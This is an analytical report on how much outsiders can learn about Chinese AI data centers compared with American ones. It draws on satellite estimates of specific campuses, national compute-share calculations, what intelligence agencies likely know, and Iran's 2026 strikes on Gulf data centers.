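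China also lacks the opponents who revealed so much in Memphis and Southaven. CNN visited Ulanqab in October 2026 and reported that public opposition to data centers is nonexistent in China, according to Antena 3's *China vrea să construiască cel mai mare centru de date din lume*. One restaurant owner there, who had to move his business because of the redevelopment, told CNN that the area was less clean than before but that he had twice as many customers. People with stronger objections may have good reason to keep quiet. Either way, if nobody sues a developer, outsiders can't find documents such as its consultant's emails in court files.

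Foreigners have also lost access to some Chinese databases. In April 2023 CNKI, the country's main academic database, suspended foreign subscribers' access to its collections of theses, conference papers and statistical yearbooks. China's Data Security Law of 2021 lets the authorities restrict exports of data they consider important. A 2023 revision of the Counter-Espionage Law widened the definition of espionage to cover documents and data that bear on national security, without specifying which. A Chinese company that sells corporate records therefore takes a risk when it serves foreign customers.

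China's mapping rules mostly affect work done inside the country. Foreigners need official approval and a Chinese partner to survey or map there, which probably rules out the drone flights that Epoch sometimes uses.

How much reporters can learn depends on the place and the subject. In Yiwu, a county in Xinjiang, Bloomberg asked eight data center operators for interviews. Some ignored the request, some refused, and others agreed but cancelled at short notice. Bloomberg reports that Xinjiang authorities are particularly suspicious of foreigners because of Western allegations of abuses against Uyghurs.

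The Spanish news agency EFE found reporting in Horinger much easier than Bloomberg did in Yiwu. ABC Color's *Mongolia Interior, la región china que pasa de la ganadería* (2026) carries EFE's interviews with a local Communist Party official, who discussed electricity prices, and with the head of a computing company, who said he installs only enough capacity for signed orders plus a 10% reserve. Officials in Inner Mongolia want investment and have reason to welcome publicity, whereas Bloomberg was asking about chips that the companies in Yiwu could not legally buy.

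### Sanctions as a reason for silence

Chinese owners learned that publicity could lead to American sanctions. According to *Trends in AI Supercomputers*, the United States often imposed sanctions in the late 2010s and early 2020s after Chinese organisations announced new supercomputers, because it was concerned about military use. The server maker Sugon, the chip designer Phytium and several national supercomputing centers were added to the Entity List, which restricts their access to American technology. In 2022 China stopped submitting systems to the Top500, a voluntary ranking of the world's fastest supercomputers. American export controls on AI chips, which began that October, gave owners another reason to say little, especially if they were using smuggled chips.

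This motive should be weaker for a company that is already under sanctions and uses Chinese chips. Huawei, which has been on the Entity List since 2019, fits this pattern because it announced its Horinger site itself. Z.ai fits less well because the location of its new data center is still not public, even though the company is also on the list and the site reportedly contains only Chinese chips. Ordinary commercial caution may explain this, as it does for many American projects before construction.

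### Who reads the Chinese sources

Language is a smaller obstacle than it once was, but overcoming it still takes staff. For *Trends in AI Supercomputers*, Konstantin Pilz and three colleagues ran automated searches for English phrases such as "AI supercomputer" and "H100 cluster", which returned more than 20,000 web pages and about 2,500 possible systems. To find systems in China and Hong Kong, they relied on two analysts who read Chinese. Few foreign research groups are likely to have such analysts to spare, but some do study Chinese sites. *China's AI Infrastructure Surge* (2025), by the intelligence company Strider and the American non-profit SCSP, includes a map of AI data centers in China and several case studies.

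Researchers may also lose a good Chinese source by citing it. Pilz and his colleagues left their method for finding Chinese systems out of the paper and avoided details that would identify the systems. They explained that some Chinese web pages had lost information or been replaced with malware after earlier public reports cited the sites. Epoch's public database of GPU clusters, which grew out of the study, also hides the names of Chinese systems and rounds their specifications.

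The researchers' caution protects their sources, but it makes their work harder to check. A reader can add up the Chinese entries in the database, but can't look up any of them to compare with a satellite image. Epoch's newer database of AI data centers does name Chinese sites and shows pictures of them. A satellite image is a safer source to reveal because the site's owner cannot delete it.

### What official figures leave out

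Even analysts who read Chinese often can't find the details they need in an announcement. *Trends in AI Supercomputers* reports that official announcements may leave out the type and number of chips, or give a performance figure without the number format. Some sources give the number of server racks, which researchers can't easily convert into a number of chips. Others publish only the combined capacity of several campuses. The researchers found similar problems in other countries, but more often in China.

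Area-wide totals reveal little about any one site, as the official figures for the Horinger New Area show. Local authorities told EFE that the area has 62 data center projects at various stages. According to official documents, it has about 150,000 petaflops (quadrillion operations a second) of computing power, including 146,000 for AI. ABC Color doesn't break these figures down by project or give the number format. An H100 performs roughly 1 petaflop in 16-bit arithmetic and 2 in 8-bit, so the AI total could equal about 148,000 H100s or only 74,000, depending on the format.

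Outsiders needed an independent estimate of Huawei's site to interpret the official total for the whole area. Epoch AI puts the site at about 160,000 petaflops in 8-bit arithmetic, which is more than the official total, so that total is probably in 16-bit arithmetic. If Huawei's chips are half as fast in that format, the site would account for a little over half of the area's AI computing.

Water figures also combine multiple sites. The state news agency Xinhua reported that data centers in Ulanqab used 1.54 million cubic metres of water in 2025, or 0.33% of the city's consumption. That total is useful to anyone worried about water on the grasslands, but it doesn't show how much each campus used.

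### Has growing secrecy hidden more of China's capacity?

Pilz and his colleagues tested whether their coverage had fallen as Chinese owners became more cautious. The number of Chinese systems they could add did fall in 2021 and 2022, but it rose again in 2024. They also compared the capacity in their dataset with estimates for the whole country by the market research firm IDC. The figures below are in petaflops of 16-bit arithmetic:

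| Year | Chinese capacity in the dataset | IDC's estimate for China | Coverage |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2020 | 10,500 | 75,000 | 14% |
| 2021 | 18,800 | 155,000 | 12% |
| 2022 | 34,600 | 260,000 | 13% |
| 2023 | 41,800 | 417,000 | 10% |
| 2024 | 146,000 | 725,000 | 20% |

Coverage of Chinese systems stayed between 10 and 20% throughout, close to the estimate for American systems. True coverage is probably somewhat higher, because IDC's totals include computers too small to count as AI supercomputers. Coverage doubled in 2024, as capacity in the dataset grew 3.5-fold in a year while IDC's estimate grew by about 70%. The discovery of a few large systems could have caused this, so the doubling deserves some caution.

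Coverage can stay steady even as outsiders learn less about each system. *Trends in AI Supercomputers* covers only about 2% of the chips that Nvidia designed for sale in China and 8,000 of the roughly 310,000 advanced Nvidia chips that ByteDance reportedly owned. The researchers found two Tencent systems but could not establish their performance or hardware. They left out 30,000 chips that probably belonged to DeepSeek because they couldn't tell whether the chips were all in one place.

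These low numbers are compatible with coverage of 10 to 20% because many Chinese announcements give a system's total performance without naming its chips. The researchers also found a plausible computer for about two thirds of the largest known Chinese training runs, compared with half of the largest worldwide, but they had official confirmation for only some of these matches. So secrecy had not hidden a growing share of China's capacity by the end of 2024, although it may have made individual systems harder to describe. The data stop in early 2025, before most of the current boom in Inner Mongolia.

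### Huawei in Horinger

Huawei's campus in Horinger is one of the best-documented AI data centers in China. Epoch has seven high-resolution images of it, along with company statements and a local government notice. The timeline below separates the evidence from Epoch's conclusions. The figures for power and computing capacity are running totals.

| Date | What Epoch saw or read | What it inferred |
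|---|---|---|
| October 2023 | Builders clearing land after an official ceremony | Construction had begun |
| June 2025 | One finished building, with fans turning | 42 MW of IT power, 19,000 H100-equivalents |
| March 2026 | Water vapour above that building, a crane over the next | No new capacity yet |
| May 2026 | Another finished building, with fans turning and cars outside | 87 MW, 41,000 H100-equivalents |
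| August 2026 | A third finished building, with fans turning | 170 MW, 81,000 H100-equivalents |
| September 2026 | Official notice of a fourth building's completion | 216 MW, 104,000 H100-equivalents by late December |

A satellite records different colours at slightly different moments, so a spinning fan leaves coloured smears in the picture. These smears are good evidence that a building is running, but they don't show how hard its chips are working. That matters because Tencent has estimated that Chinese computing centers use less than 30% of their graphics processors' capacity on average, according to Chinese press reports cited by ABC Color.

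Epoch AI used the local government's notice to help date the fourth building, as it had used a state building filing in Abilene. According to the notice, the building went through its "completion acceptance filing" around 23 September. Epoch took this to mean that the structure was finished, which fits the low level of construction activity in August, and allowed three more months for Huawei to install the servers. The notice did not provide the power or chip figures.

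Epoch bases its power figures on its usual cooling calculation and an assumption about empty racks. Xataka's *China tiene la energía, pero no los chips* reports that the cooling equipment on the four buildings could support 286 MW. Epoch multiplies each building's capacity by the occupancy rate reported for the Horinger New Area, about 76%. That would lower the total to 217 MW, close to the 216 MW in Epoch's timeline.

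But the 76% is an average for the whole area, and Huawei's own halls may be fuller or emptier. If every rack were in use, the three running buildings would have about 224 MW instead of 170. Epoch doesn't describe a discount of this kind in its general method, so comparisons with American sites may make Horinger look somewhat smaller than it is.

Epoch checked the 286 MW estimate against two others, 304 MW based on the electricity supply and 230 MW based on the backup generators. Both are within about 20% of it. An American analyst would probably look for an air permit next, but the evidence Epoch describes for Horinger doesn't include one.

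The chips are the least certain part. Epoch estimates from Huawei's sales that the company has installed about 105,000 Ascend 910C chips and 8,000 of the older 910B. A new view of the chips can change an estimate a great deal, as it did when Epoch revised its estimate for Huawei's Wuhu site.

Even a large error in the estimate of Horinger's capacity would leave it much smaller than Colossus 2, the biggest American site. Epoch AI's *AI data centers* put Horinger's capacity at 7% of Colossus 2's in early November 2026. With Epoch's higher figure for Colossus 2 at the end of the month, the share would be about 5.5%.

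Plans for the site are harder to verify. Epoch expects another building to raise the total to 351 MW and 141,000 H100-equivalents in February 2028. It saw the building under construction, but the projection depends on a report that it can hold 100,000 of Huawei's next-generation chips. Another report suggests that an unconfirmed second phase could eventually bring the campus to as many as 50 buildings.

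### VNET in Ulanqab and Alibaba in Zhangbei

Epoch has fewer images of two other large sites, and its conclusions about them depend more heavily on assumptions:

| | Huawei, Horinger | VNET, Ulanqab | Alibaba, Zhangbei |
|---|---|---|---|
| High-resolution images | 7 | 4 | 2 |
| Latest image | August 2026 | May 2026 | December 2025 |
| IT power | 170 MW | 221 MW | 169 MW |
| H100-equivalents | 81,000 | 123,000 | 32,000 |
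| Chip owner | Huawei | ByteDance (speculative) | Alibaba |
| Chips (estimated) | Ascend 910C and 910B | Ascend 910C | Nvidia H20 |

VNET has publicised much about its campus. It announced a signing ceremony with the city government in March 2024, as land clearing began. It has described the site as oriented towards large language models and able to handle training, which is more than many American operators disclose about a site's workload. The campus is part of a 10 GW programme in which VNET plans to build three gigawatt-scale clusters by 2036.

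Outsiders are less sure when VNET's buildings in Ulanqab started running. Epoch AI assumed that each would open three months after its structure was complete, and so added 133 MW to its estimate in November 2025. Epoch also cites an expectation that China Unicom's data centers in the same city would take at least six months per phase. If VNET's buildings had needed six months for their equipment, those 133 MW would have arrived in early 2026 instead. The difference hardly affects the total by late 2026, but it does change the estimate of how fast China was building.

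The largest numbers for the site are projections. Epoch expects nine buildings to provide 700 MW and 388,000 H100-equivalents in the third quarter of 2027, more than three times the current estimate. The later buildings have taken about two years to go from cleared land to operation, compared with one year for the earlier ones. Satellite images can reveal further delays, but they won't establish whether ByteDance is the customer.

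Epoch AI's *Alibaba Zhangbei* describes a December 2025 picture of the Zhangbei site in which snow had settled in the fan openings of some cooling units but not others. Warm air from a running unit would have melted the snow, so the snow-covered units were probably off. At that point Epoch counted 85 MW as operational.

Epoch then assumed that Alibaba would finish the remaining buildings by 3 January 2026, and doubled its estimate to 169 MW. The most recent high-resolution image was taken nearly two weeks before that date, so half of the site's listed capacity depends on builders having finished on schedule. They have probably finished by now, but Epoch has not published an image that confirms it.

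The chips make an even larger difference. Zhangbei has about as much power as Horinger but less than half the estimated computing capacity, because Epoch thinks Alibaba uses Nvidia's H20, which Nvidia weakened to comply with American export controls. If Zhangbei had the same capacity per megawatt as VNET's site, it would have about 94,000 H100-equivalents instead of 32,000.

### A publicised campus with unnamed customers

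Envision has revealed nearly as much about its campus in Ulanqab as the owner of an American site typically would. Global Times' *Envision, DeepSeek’s Ulanqab pivot taps China’s energy strengths, natl plan* (2026) reports the company's figures of 120,000 square metres and room for a million graphics processors. The newsletter SemiAnalysis visited in September 2026 and saw one of the halls operating. It learned that Envision plans to provide up to 800 MW of IT power in four phases by the end of 2027, according to Tom's Hardware's *China builds massive 800-megawatt AI data center campus*. The customers are two internet companies that the report does not name.

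Lebanon24's *ستارغيت الصيني.. مجمع عملاق للذكاء الاصطناعي يُشيّد خلال 15 شهراً* reports that Al Jazeera's open-source unit also used satellite images to trace the site from farmland and a small village in July 2025 to a working data center about 15 months later. The accounts disagree on some details. Envision announced on 6 August that the campus had started operating, while Lebanon24 reports that customers received the first phase in late October. Lebanon24 gives that phase's capacity as nearly 200 MW, while the account of SemiAnalysis's visit gives 120 MW. Cooling and other overhead could explain part of the gap, but probably not all.

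CNN's reporters saw the names of companies, including Huawei, VNET and the video platform Kuaishou, on the walls of other data centers in Ulanqab. A visitor can therefore learn who owns or operates some buildings from their signs, but the signs on VNET's and Envision's campuses would not help identify either company's customer.

### The Xinjiang documents

Reporters can learn a lot about planned Chinese sites if they collect enough paperwork. A July 2025 Bloomberg investigation used Chinese documents to examine 39 planned data centers in Xinjiang and neighbouring Qinghai, whose developers wanted more than 115,000 restricted Nvidia H100 or H200 chips. According to The Decoder, about 70% of the planned computing capacity would go into one complex in Yiwu.

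The documents gave details of some projects. Nyocor, a Chinese energy company, planned to install 250 servers with about 2,000 chips in its first phase and lease them to Infinigence AI, a computing company. Local authorities were offering free electricity quotas and operating subsidies. Bloomberg also confirmed that a data center was under construction on the outskirts of Yiwu, according to The Asia Business Daily's *China Secures 115,000 Nvidia AI Chips to Build Data Centers*.

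The companies named restricted chips in documents that foreigners could read, probably because they were writing for the Chinese officials who would approve and subsidise the projects. Those officials wanted to know what they would get. The companies did not explain in the documents how they would obtain the chips, and both they and state officials declined to comment when Bloomberg asked.

Bloomberg says it had no evidence that China had amassed 115,000 banned chips or could do so, or that smaller numbers already in the country had gone to central locations. The people familiar with American inquiries believed that China had some banned chips, but they knew of no smuggling network that could obtain more than 100,000 and send them to one place. None of them said they had known of the build-out.

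If the complex in Yiwu received 70% of the 115,000 planned chips, it would have about 80,000, roughly the capacity that Epoch now estimates for Huawei's site in Horinger. Outsiders inferred the chips in Horinger from machinery they saw running, whereas in Yiwu they read about the chips and saw construction but couldn't establish whether the chips were there. Developers may also exaggerate their plans when they apply for subsidies, so the 115,000 figure is better evidence of their ambitions than of the site's capacity.

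### DeepSeek and Z.ai

DeepSeek's planned gigawatt data center in Ulanqab would be several times larger than Huawei's current site in Horinger, but much of what outsiders know about the DeepSeek project comes from unnamed sources. 凤凰网科技 reports that DeepSeek plans to build its own facility and rent space from other companies. The Next Web notes that DeepSeek has not acknowledged the project.

DeepSeek's job advertisements had already revealed part of the plan. 陳 reports in *中美搶攻AI算力高地！彭博：DeepSeek計畫在內蒙古建一座1GW級AI資料中心* that DeepSeek advertised for a data center delivery manager and a maintenance engineer in Ulanqab in April 2026, three months before Bloomberg's article. DeepSeek told applicants for another job that they would help build a gigawatt-scale campus, though the job could be in Hangzhou, Beijing or Inner Mongolia. The advertisements support the sources' account of the city and the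 approximate size, but they don't reveal the schedule or identify a plot of land.

Unnamed sources have also described the site's chips and workload. TechNode reports that DeepSeek plans to install at least 160,000 of Huawei's Ascend 950DT chips and use them to answer users' requests, with no current plans to train models on them. In its projection for Horinger, Epoch counts each of these chips as about half an H100, so 160,000 would provide roughly 80,000 H100-equivalents. They would fill only part of the data center, and the schedule depends on how many chips Huawei can make. DeepSeek could still change its plan and train models there.

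Outsiders know even less about Z.ai's gigawatt site. Only one unnamed person reported its completion, and that person didn't identify the chip supplier. Tom's Hardware suggests Huawei, because Z.ai reportedly trained an earlier model entirely on Huawei's chips. That is a sensible guess, but Z.ai could have bought from a different Chinese supplier for the new site.

The reports even conflict on whether the site is finished. The first report described construction as complete, but 凤凰网科技 later wrote, on 31 July 2026, that Z.ai was still building a gigawatt project, and that a data center of that size would be far larger than any a Chinese company was operating. Both accounts may be right if Z.ai had finished the buildings but was running only a small part of the equipment. An analyst who knew the site's location could settle much of this by looking at the cooling fans.

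Z.ai's source also said the company had built or was operating several clusters of more than 10,000 chips each. If some of these are in other companies' data centers, outsiders may already have pictures of the buildings without knowing Z.ai uses them. Even a researcher who found a new gigawatt campus in Inner Mongolia would need a document or a source to connect it with Z.ai.

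## How large is the difference, and does it hold for intelligence services?

American sites greatly outnumber Chinese ones in Epoch AI's database, but the count exaggerates the difference in visibility because the United States also has far more AI chips. Globaia's *The Build-out*, a chart of Epoch's data, showed three Chinese sites among 86 in September 2026. By late November Epoch AI covered 99 sites, and at least five were Chinese:

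| Site | IT power (MW) | H100-equivalents |
|---|---|---|
| VNET, Ulanqab | 221 | 123,000 |
| Huawei, Wuhu | 197 | 53,000 |
| Huawei, Horinger | 170 | 81,000 |
| Alibaba, Zhangbei | 169 | 32,000 |
| Envision, Ulanqab | 118 | about 60,000 (assumed) |
| Total | 875 | about 350,000 |

The last row before the total is based on the assumption that Envision's halls hold about as much computing per megawatt as the other two sites in Inner Mongolia. The other figures are Epoch's. There may be more Chinese sites among the 99, so the totals are minimums.

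The 99 sites have 15.7 GW of IT power in total. At least 40 are in the United States, including 37 in five states (Texas, Ohio, Virginia, Nebraska and Iowa). The five largest American sites have 4.4 GW, five times as much as the five Chinese sites. Malaysia has at least two sites, one of them with 473 MW. If all the other sites were American, the United States would have about 14.4 GW, but the true figure is somewhat lower because the database also covers a few other countries.

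### How much of China's capacity have outsiders located?

A fairer test compares China's share of the located capacity with its share of all capacity. The five Chinese sites have 5.6% of the located power (875 MW out of 15,700 MW) and an estimated 2.1% of the located computing. The computing estimate uses the ratio in Globaia (2026), which gives totals of 13.9 million H100-equivalents and 13.3 GW for the 86 sites in September. At that ratio, 15.7 GW comes to about 16.5 million H100-equivalents.

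Estimates of China's share of the world's AI capacity range from 5 to 15%, depending on what researchers count:

| What the estimate counts | China's share of all capacity | China's share of located capacity |
|---|---|---|
| Power, by chip owner | 11.5% | 5.6% |
| Computing, by chip owner | 5% | 2.1% |
| Computing, by where the chips ended up since 2022 | 10% | 2.1% |
| Computing in known AI supercomputers, early 2025 | 15% | 2.1% |

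The first two estimates come from Europe 2031's *Compute Forecast*, which uses Epoch AI's data on chip owners. They differ because Chinese chips need more power for the same work. Epoch based the third on customs records and Chinese production figures, and its *Geopolitics of AI* puts the American share on that measure at 72%. The 15% figure comes from *Trends in AI Supercomputers* and deserves the least weight, because it is the oldest and covers only the systems the researchers had found.

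China is under-represented on every measure. Excluding the oldest estimate, its share of located capacity is between one-fifth and one-half of what it would be if outsiders could find Chinese capacity as easily as capacity elsewhere.

Epoch estimates that the 16.5 million H100-equivalents located so far are 45% of the world's total, which would be about 37 million. China would have about 1.8 million if its share is 5%, or 3.7 million if it is 10%. Outsiders have therefore located between 10 and 19% of China's computing and about half of the computing in the rest of the world.

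The 45% could be badly wrong, since Epoch's 90% interval runs from 30 to 78%. But a different value would not change the ratio between coverage in China and coverage elsewhere, because both would rise or fall by the same proportion. A bigger concern is that Epoch supplied most of the data on both sides of the comparison. If Epoch has misjudged how many chips Chinese companies own, several of these results are wrong in the same direction.

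Two estimates in the newsletter ChinaTalk offer a partial check. In *How Much Compute Does China Have?*, Aqib Zakaria added up the chips that China had bought legally, smuggled in, made itself or could use remotely abroad, and got about 2.8 million H100-equivalents. In *How Much Compute Does China Have? A Demand-Side Analysis*, Nick Corvino estimated that serving users and training models requires at least 558,000 H100-equivalents. He then assumed that only 20% of China's chips are operating at any moment, which also gives 2.8 million. If that total is right, outsiders have located about an eighth of the capacity available to China.

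Both estimates are very uncertain, so their agreement is weaker evidence than it looks. Corvino considers 10 to 30% plausible for the share of chips in operation, which gives a range of 1.9 to 5.6 million under his method. Zakaria is confident only that the result is correct within an order of magnitude.

The Chinese government publishes a national total, but it doesn't settle the matter. *China's AI compute centers* (Tao, 2025) reports an official figure of 788,000 petaflops in 16-bit arithmetic for June 2025, equivalent to about 800,000 H100s. The market research firm IDC expected a little over a million petaflops by the end of that year. Epoch's estimates imply about 2 million H100-equivalents at that point, of which it thinks roughly a third were smuggled. Smuggled chips could explain much of the gap between the official figure and Epoch's if the official count leaves them out.

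### Why are so few Chinese sites on the list?

If Chinese computing were as easy to locate as everyone else's, it would make up 5 to 10% of the located total, or between 0.8 and 1.7 million H100-equivalents. The known Chinese sites have only 0.35 million, which leaves a shortfall of roughly 0.5 to 1.3 million to explain.

China's smaller capacity can't explain this difference, because the calculation already adjusts for capacity. Smaller capacity does explain much of the raw difference between the two countries. By the customs estimate, the United States has about seven times as much computing as China, so it would dominate any list even if both countries published everything.

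Chinese companies also use computing abroad, particularly in Malaysia. Singapore stopped approving new data centers in 2019 because they were straining its land, water and energy, and Malaysia welcomed the industry, according to The Star's *How Malaysia’s data centres became the engine powering China’s AI ambitions* (2025). Nikkei Asia's *Malaysia's data center boom* reports that ByteDance and Tencent have a presence in the state of Johor, as do Microsoft and Oracle. Epoch AI notes that current American export controls generally allow Chinese customers to rent chips abroad, with restrictions on certain uses and companies.

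One campus in Johor Bahru has more computing power than the five known Chinese sites combined. Epoch AI's *DayOne Nusajaya* estimates 584,000 H100-equivalents there, but Epoch doesn't know who owns the chips. If Chinese companies owned them all, the campus would account for the smaller shortfall of half a million, which is based on ownership. It would not account for the larger one, which is based on chips that ended up in China. Rented chips account for neither shortfall, because they belong to someone else and are outside China. They matter mainly because they give Chinese developers more computing power than China's data centers would suggest.

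(Some chips that appear to be in Malaysia may not have stayed there. China recorded $3.8 billion of server imports from Malaysia in 2024 and 2025, while Malaysia recorded only $0.6 billion of exports, a pattern that Epoch considers consistent with smuggling.)

Smaller sites could explain the whole shortfall. Epoch's database is meant to cover data centers that will have roughly 100 MW or more of IT power when complete. The threshold is lower outside the United States, which should improve its coverage of China, but small sites are still harder to find. At VNET's computing per megawatt, a 50 MW site would have about 28,000 H100-equivalents, so 17 to 47 such sites would account for the shortfall. China already had 60 "intelligent computing" centers in 2023, along with 633 large data centers of all kinds, according to *More than Meets the AI* (Hanso, 2025).

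This explanation works only if China's chips are more scattered than America's, since the United States has small sites too. There is some evidence that they are. Tom's Hardware's *China is converting farmland into data centers* relays a Financial Times report that China wants to consolidate its dispersed computing, partly through new sites at Wuhu.

Researchers have also spent less time looking in China. Epoch's database covered 13 sites when it launched in November 2025, all of them American. Since September 2026 the total has grown by 13, and at least two of the additions are Chinese, a higher proportion than China's share of the world's computing. Commercial directories seem to have a similar bias. Baxtel's *China Data Center Market* lists 303 facilities of all kinds, fewer than half the number of large ones that China counted in 2023, and its two most popular entries are in Hong Kong.

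The best evidence that search effort matters is *Trends in AI Supercomputers*, which covered China about as well as the United States with help from analysts who read Chinese. However, the researchers were looking for systems described in documents, which is easier than finding the buildings. Some of the gap in public knowledge also exists because Epoch chooses to withhold details of Chinese clusters.

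Secrecy could still account for much of the shortfall. If Z.ai's gigawatt site were full of chips like those at Horinger, it would have about 480,000 H100-equivalents, nearly enough to close the smaller gap on its own. But Z.ai had reportedly switched on only part of the site.

The available data don't show exactly how much of the shortfall each cause explains. Small sites and uneven research effort probably explain more of it than deliberate concealment, because there is direct evidence for both and either could be large enough to account for the shortfall. In that case, the gap could shrink quickly if more people looked.

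### What do the two governments know?

Intelligence agencies don't depend on Epoch's choice of sites or its budget for satellite images. In the United States, the National Reconnaissance Office runs spy satellites and another agency analyses the images. China has military imaging satellites and a growing commercial fleet. Neither government is known to have published a list of the other's AI data centers, so any comparison of what they know must rest on indirect evidence.

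Chinese analysts hardly need satellites to find the largest American sites, because news reports give their names and towns. They can also get pictures. MizarVision's images of American military activity during the Iran war show that even a Chinese company can track things that are harder to follow than buildings. In February 2023 the United States shot down a Chinese balloon that had crossed the country. The US government called it a spy balloon, while the Chinese government said it was a civilian weather research craft.

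The discovery of new Chinese missile silos in 2021 is a useful precedent for what American agencies could find in China. Researchers at a California institute used commercial satellite images to find about 120 silos under construction in the desert near Yumen, in Gansu. The Federation of American Scientists soon found a second field in Xinjiang. China had not announced either field. The comparison isn't exact, because silo fields have a distinctive pattern and data centers look more like warehouses. But if outside researchers could find an unannounced military project in western China, American agencies with better satellites and far more staff should be able to find a campus of large buildings there.

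Governments may also know about a site for years before the public does, so public information can badly understate what they know. In September 2009 the American, British and French leaders revealed that Iran was building a uranium enrichment plant inside a mountain near Qom. American officials said they had been following it for years.

Some evidence suggests that parts of the American government know little more than the public. Federal Reserve staff (2026) used Epoch's data to compare countries' AI computing, treated the Chinese figures as a lower bound, and left China out of their chart of planned expansion because they had too little information. The officials Bloomberg interviewed about banned chips had not known about the build-out in Xinjiang. But central bank economists and export control investigators may not see what spy satellites photograph, and would probably not cite it if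 they did.

Zakaria, writing in ChinaTalk, is more worried. He hopes that the United States secretly has a credible estimate of China's computing, but he writes as if it may not. He wants the government to require cloud companies to identify their customers so that it can learn how much computing Chinese companies rent. His two greatest sources of uncertainty are remote access and smuggling, and satellites can't measure either. Epoch estimates that between 290,000 and 1.6 million H100-equivalents were smuggled through 2025, a range wide enough to change China's total substantially.

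American agencies could therefore have a nearly complete list of China's large data centers and still not know how much computing power China has. They would need other sources, such as informants, intercepted messages or access to a company's computers, to learn which chips the data centers contain and whose models run on them. Chinese agencies have the same problem in the United States, though SpaceX's filing and similar public disclosures have revealed some of this information.

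The difference in visibility is probably smaller for governments than for the public. Both governments likely know where most sites of hundreds of megawatts are. This is an inference from their known abilities and past cases, and no official statement confirms it.

### Could either country hide a gigawatt site?

A government could hide much about a gigawatt data center, but it would have trouble hiding the building. Lebanon24 reports that the first phase of Envision's campus in Ulanqab occupies about 45 hectares. Al Jazeera's analysts followed its construction in satellite images, but the company had publicised the project, so their work doesn't show that they could have found the site unaided. A government that regularly photographs the whole region would have had more than a year to notice the construction.

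The power supply is also hard to hide. A gigawatt is about the output of a large nuclear reactor, and it has to come through high-voltage lines or from a power plant nearby. Envision's campus relies on wind farms with a capacity of 420 MW, along with batteries. Putting the halls underground would hide them, but the computers' heat would still have to reach the air or a body of water.

None of these signs proves that a site is a data center. A large aluminium smelter can use a gigawatt too, and an owner who wanted to mislead people studying satellite images could build near heavy industry or give the buildings an unusual design. But construction would take a long time and involve thousands of workers, any of whom might talk or post a picture. The disguise might fool a research institute that checks a site twice a year, but a government that had noticed the power lines would have a reason to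 keep looking.

A secret American site would face the same physical limits. Building it on a military base rather than private land would make it easier to keep out of the public record, but Chinese satellites could still photograph it. The United States also has a more open press than China and more residents who object to data centers, so the secret would probably come out sooner.

China's shortage of chips is another reason to doubt that it has several unnoticed gigawatt sites full of chips. Epoch's estimate for Horinger works out to about 660 Huawei chips per megawatt. At that rate, a gigawatt site would need about 660,000, and Tom's Hardware reports that Huawei shipped around 812,000 AI chips in all of 2025. Newer chips would change the number needed, and smuggled or other Chinese chips could add to the supply, but China can still put up buildings much faster than it can fill them. An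 intelligence agency is therefore more likely to overestimate how many chips a known Chinese campus holds than to miss a full one.

Small sites are harder to spot. A 20 MW data center does not need a power line that would stand out in an industrial district, and its owner can put it in an existing building. In 2010 North Korea showed visiting American scientists a modern hall with about 2,000 uranium centrifuges inside an old building at Yongbyon, a complex that satellites had watched for decades. American intelligence may have suspected something, but the visitors were astonished, because outside experts had not expected such a hall from years of satellite pictures.

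Fifty 20 MW sites would have as much power as one gigawatt campus, but finding all of them would be far harder. They would also be less useful for a single large training run. However, *Trends in AI Supercomputers* suggests that companies may increasingly train models across several locations, since few places can supply enough power for the largest systems. Scattered sites already work well for answering customers' questions. A country could therefore hide much of the computing it uses to run AI models more easily than the computing it uses to train the largest ones.

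## Which country does the difference leave more exposed?

The simple argument is that America's largest AI data centers are public, so America is the easier target. A Chinese military planner can find their names, towns and building schedules in the news, while an American planner who used only public sources would find a small part of China's computing capacity. But this difference leaves the United States more exposed only if several other things are also true:

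- China needs the public information to find the sites.
- China's forces or agents can reach them.
- The damage would set American AI back by enough to justify an attack.
- China's leaders would accept the risk of American retaliation.

China probably does not need the public information, since each government likely knows where most of the other's large sites are. During the Cold War, governments kept lists of enemy airfields, missile silos and the facilities that served them, and *AI Sovereignty* (2026) describes clusters of data centers as plausible candidates for similar lists. The other conditions are harder to test, because neither country is known to have bombed the other's data centers. The closest precedent comes from the Persian Gulf.

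### What Iran attacked

The United States and Israel attacked Iran on 28 February 2026. Before sunrise the next day, Iranian drones hit two data centers in the United Arab Emirates belonging to Amazon Web Services (AWS), Amazon's cloud computing business. Debris from a nearby strike damaged a third AWS data center, in Bahrain, according to *Iranian Data Strikes Shake Global Digital Infrastructure*, a commentary from the British defence think tank RUSI. The attack was probably the first deliberate bombing of data centers in a conflict, according to Kahn (2026) in *Iran’s attacks on Amazon data centers in UAE, Bahrain signal a new kind of war*.

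Banks, payment systems and ride-hailing apps across the Gulf were disrupted. Two of AWS's three data center zones in the Emirates went offline for more than 24 hours, according to The Next Web's *Iran threatens to destroy OpenAI’s $30bn Stargate data centre in Abu Dhabi* (2026). In April another incident damaged a second AWS site in Bahrain. Amazon said in September that it still could not restore its services in Bahrain and parts of the Emirates, and it had not restored them by late October, according to EnterpriseAM's *Gulf champions and Western firms are staying the course on AI infrastructure* (2026).

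RUSI's analysts think Iran very probably meant to hit the two sites in the Emirates, because it was striking other targets in the Gulf fairly precisely. It is less clear whether Iran meant to hit the site in Bahrain. Iran's Fars News Agency claimed that the site was a deliberate target, but Iran had an obvious reason to present an accident as a success, and AWS attributed the damage to a strike nearby.

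Fars also gave a strange reason for the Bahrain attack, which was to identify the part these centers played in enemy military and intelligence work. RUSI considers it highly unlikely that Iran knew whether American or Israeli forces used the data centers it hit. Even without knowing, Iran could hurt the Gulf's reputation as a safe place to invest, or disrupt daily life, by hitting a large building with a famous American owner.

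Iran's threats soon covered many more places. By 12 March Tasnim, a news agency with ties to Iran's Revolutionary Guard, had published a list of 29 offices, data centers and research hubs in Qatar, Israel, the Emirates and Bahrain. They belonged to seven American companies, including Amazon, Google and Nvidia, according to All Israel News. Euronews (2026) reported that the list included several offices in Tel Aviv. Companies publish their office addresses, so Tasnim could have compiled much of its list from public information.

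On 31 March the Guard warned that 18 companies in the Gulf would be "legitimate targets", according to Asia Society. Most were American, but w.media's *Iran directly threatens Stargate UAE* (2026) reports that the list also included G42, an Emirati AI company. Two days later Iran claimed to have struck an Oracle data center in Dubai. Dubai's media office called the claim "fake news", then confirmed that debris from an interception had fallen on the front of an Oracle building. Some later accounts describe an attack that damaged a data center, which Dubai did not confirm.

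### The threat to Stargate UAE

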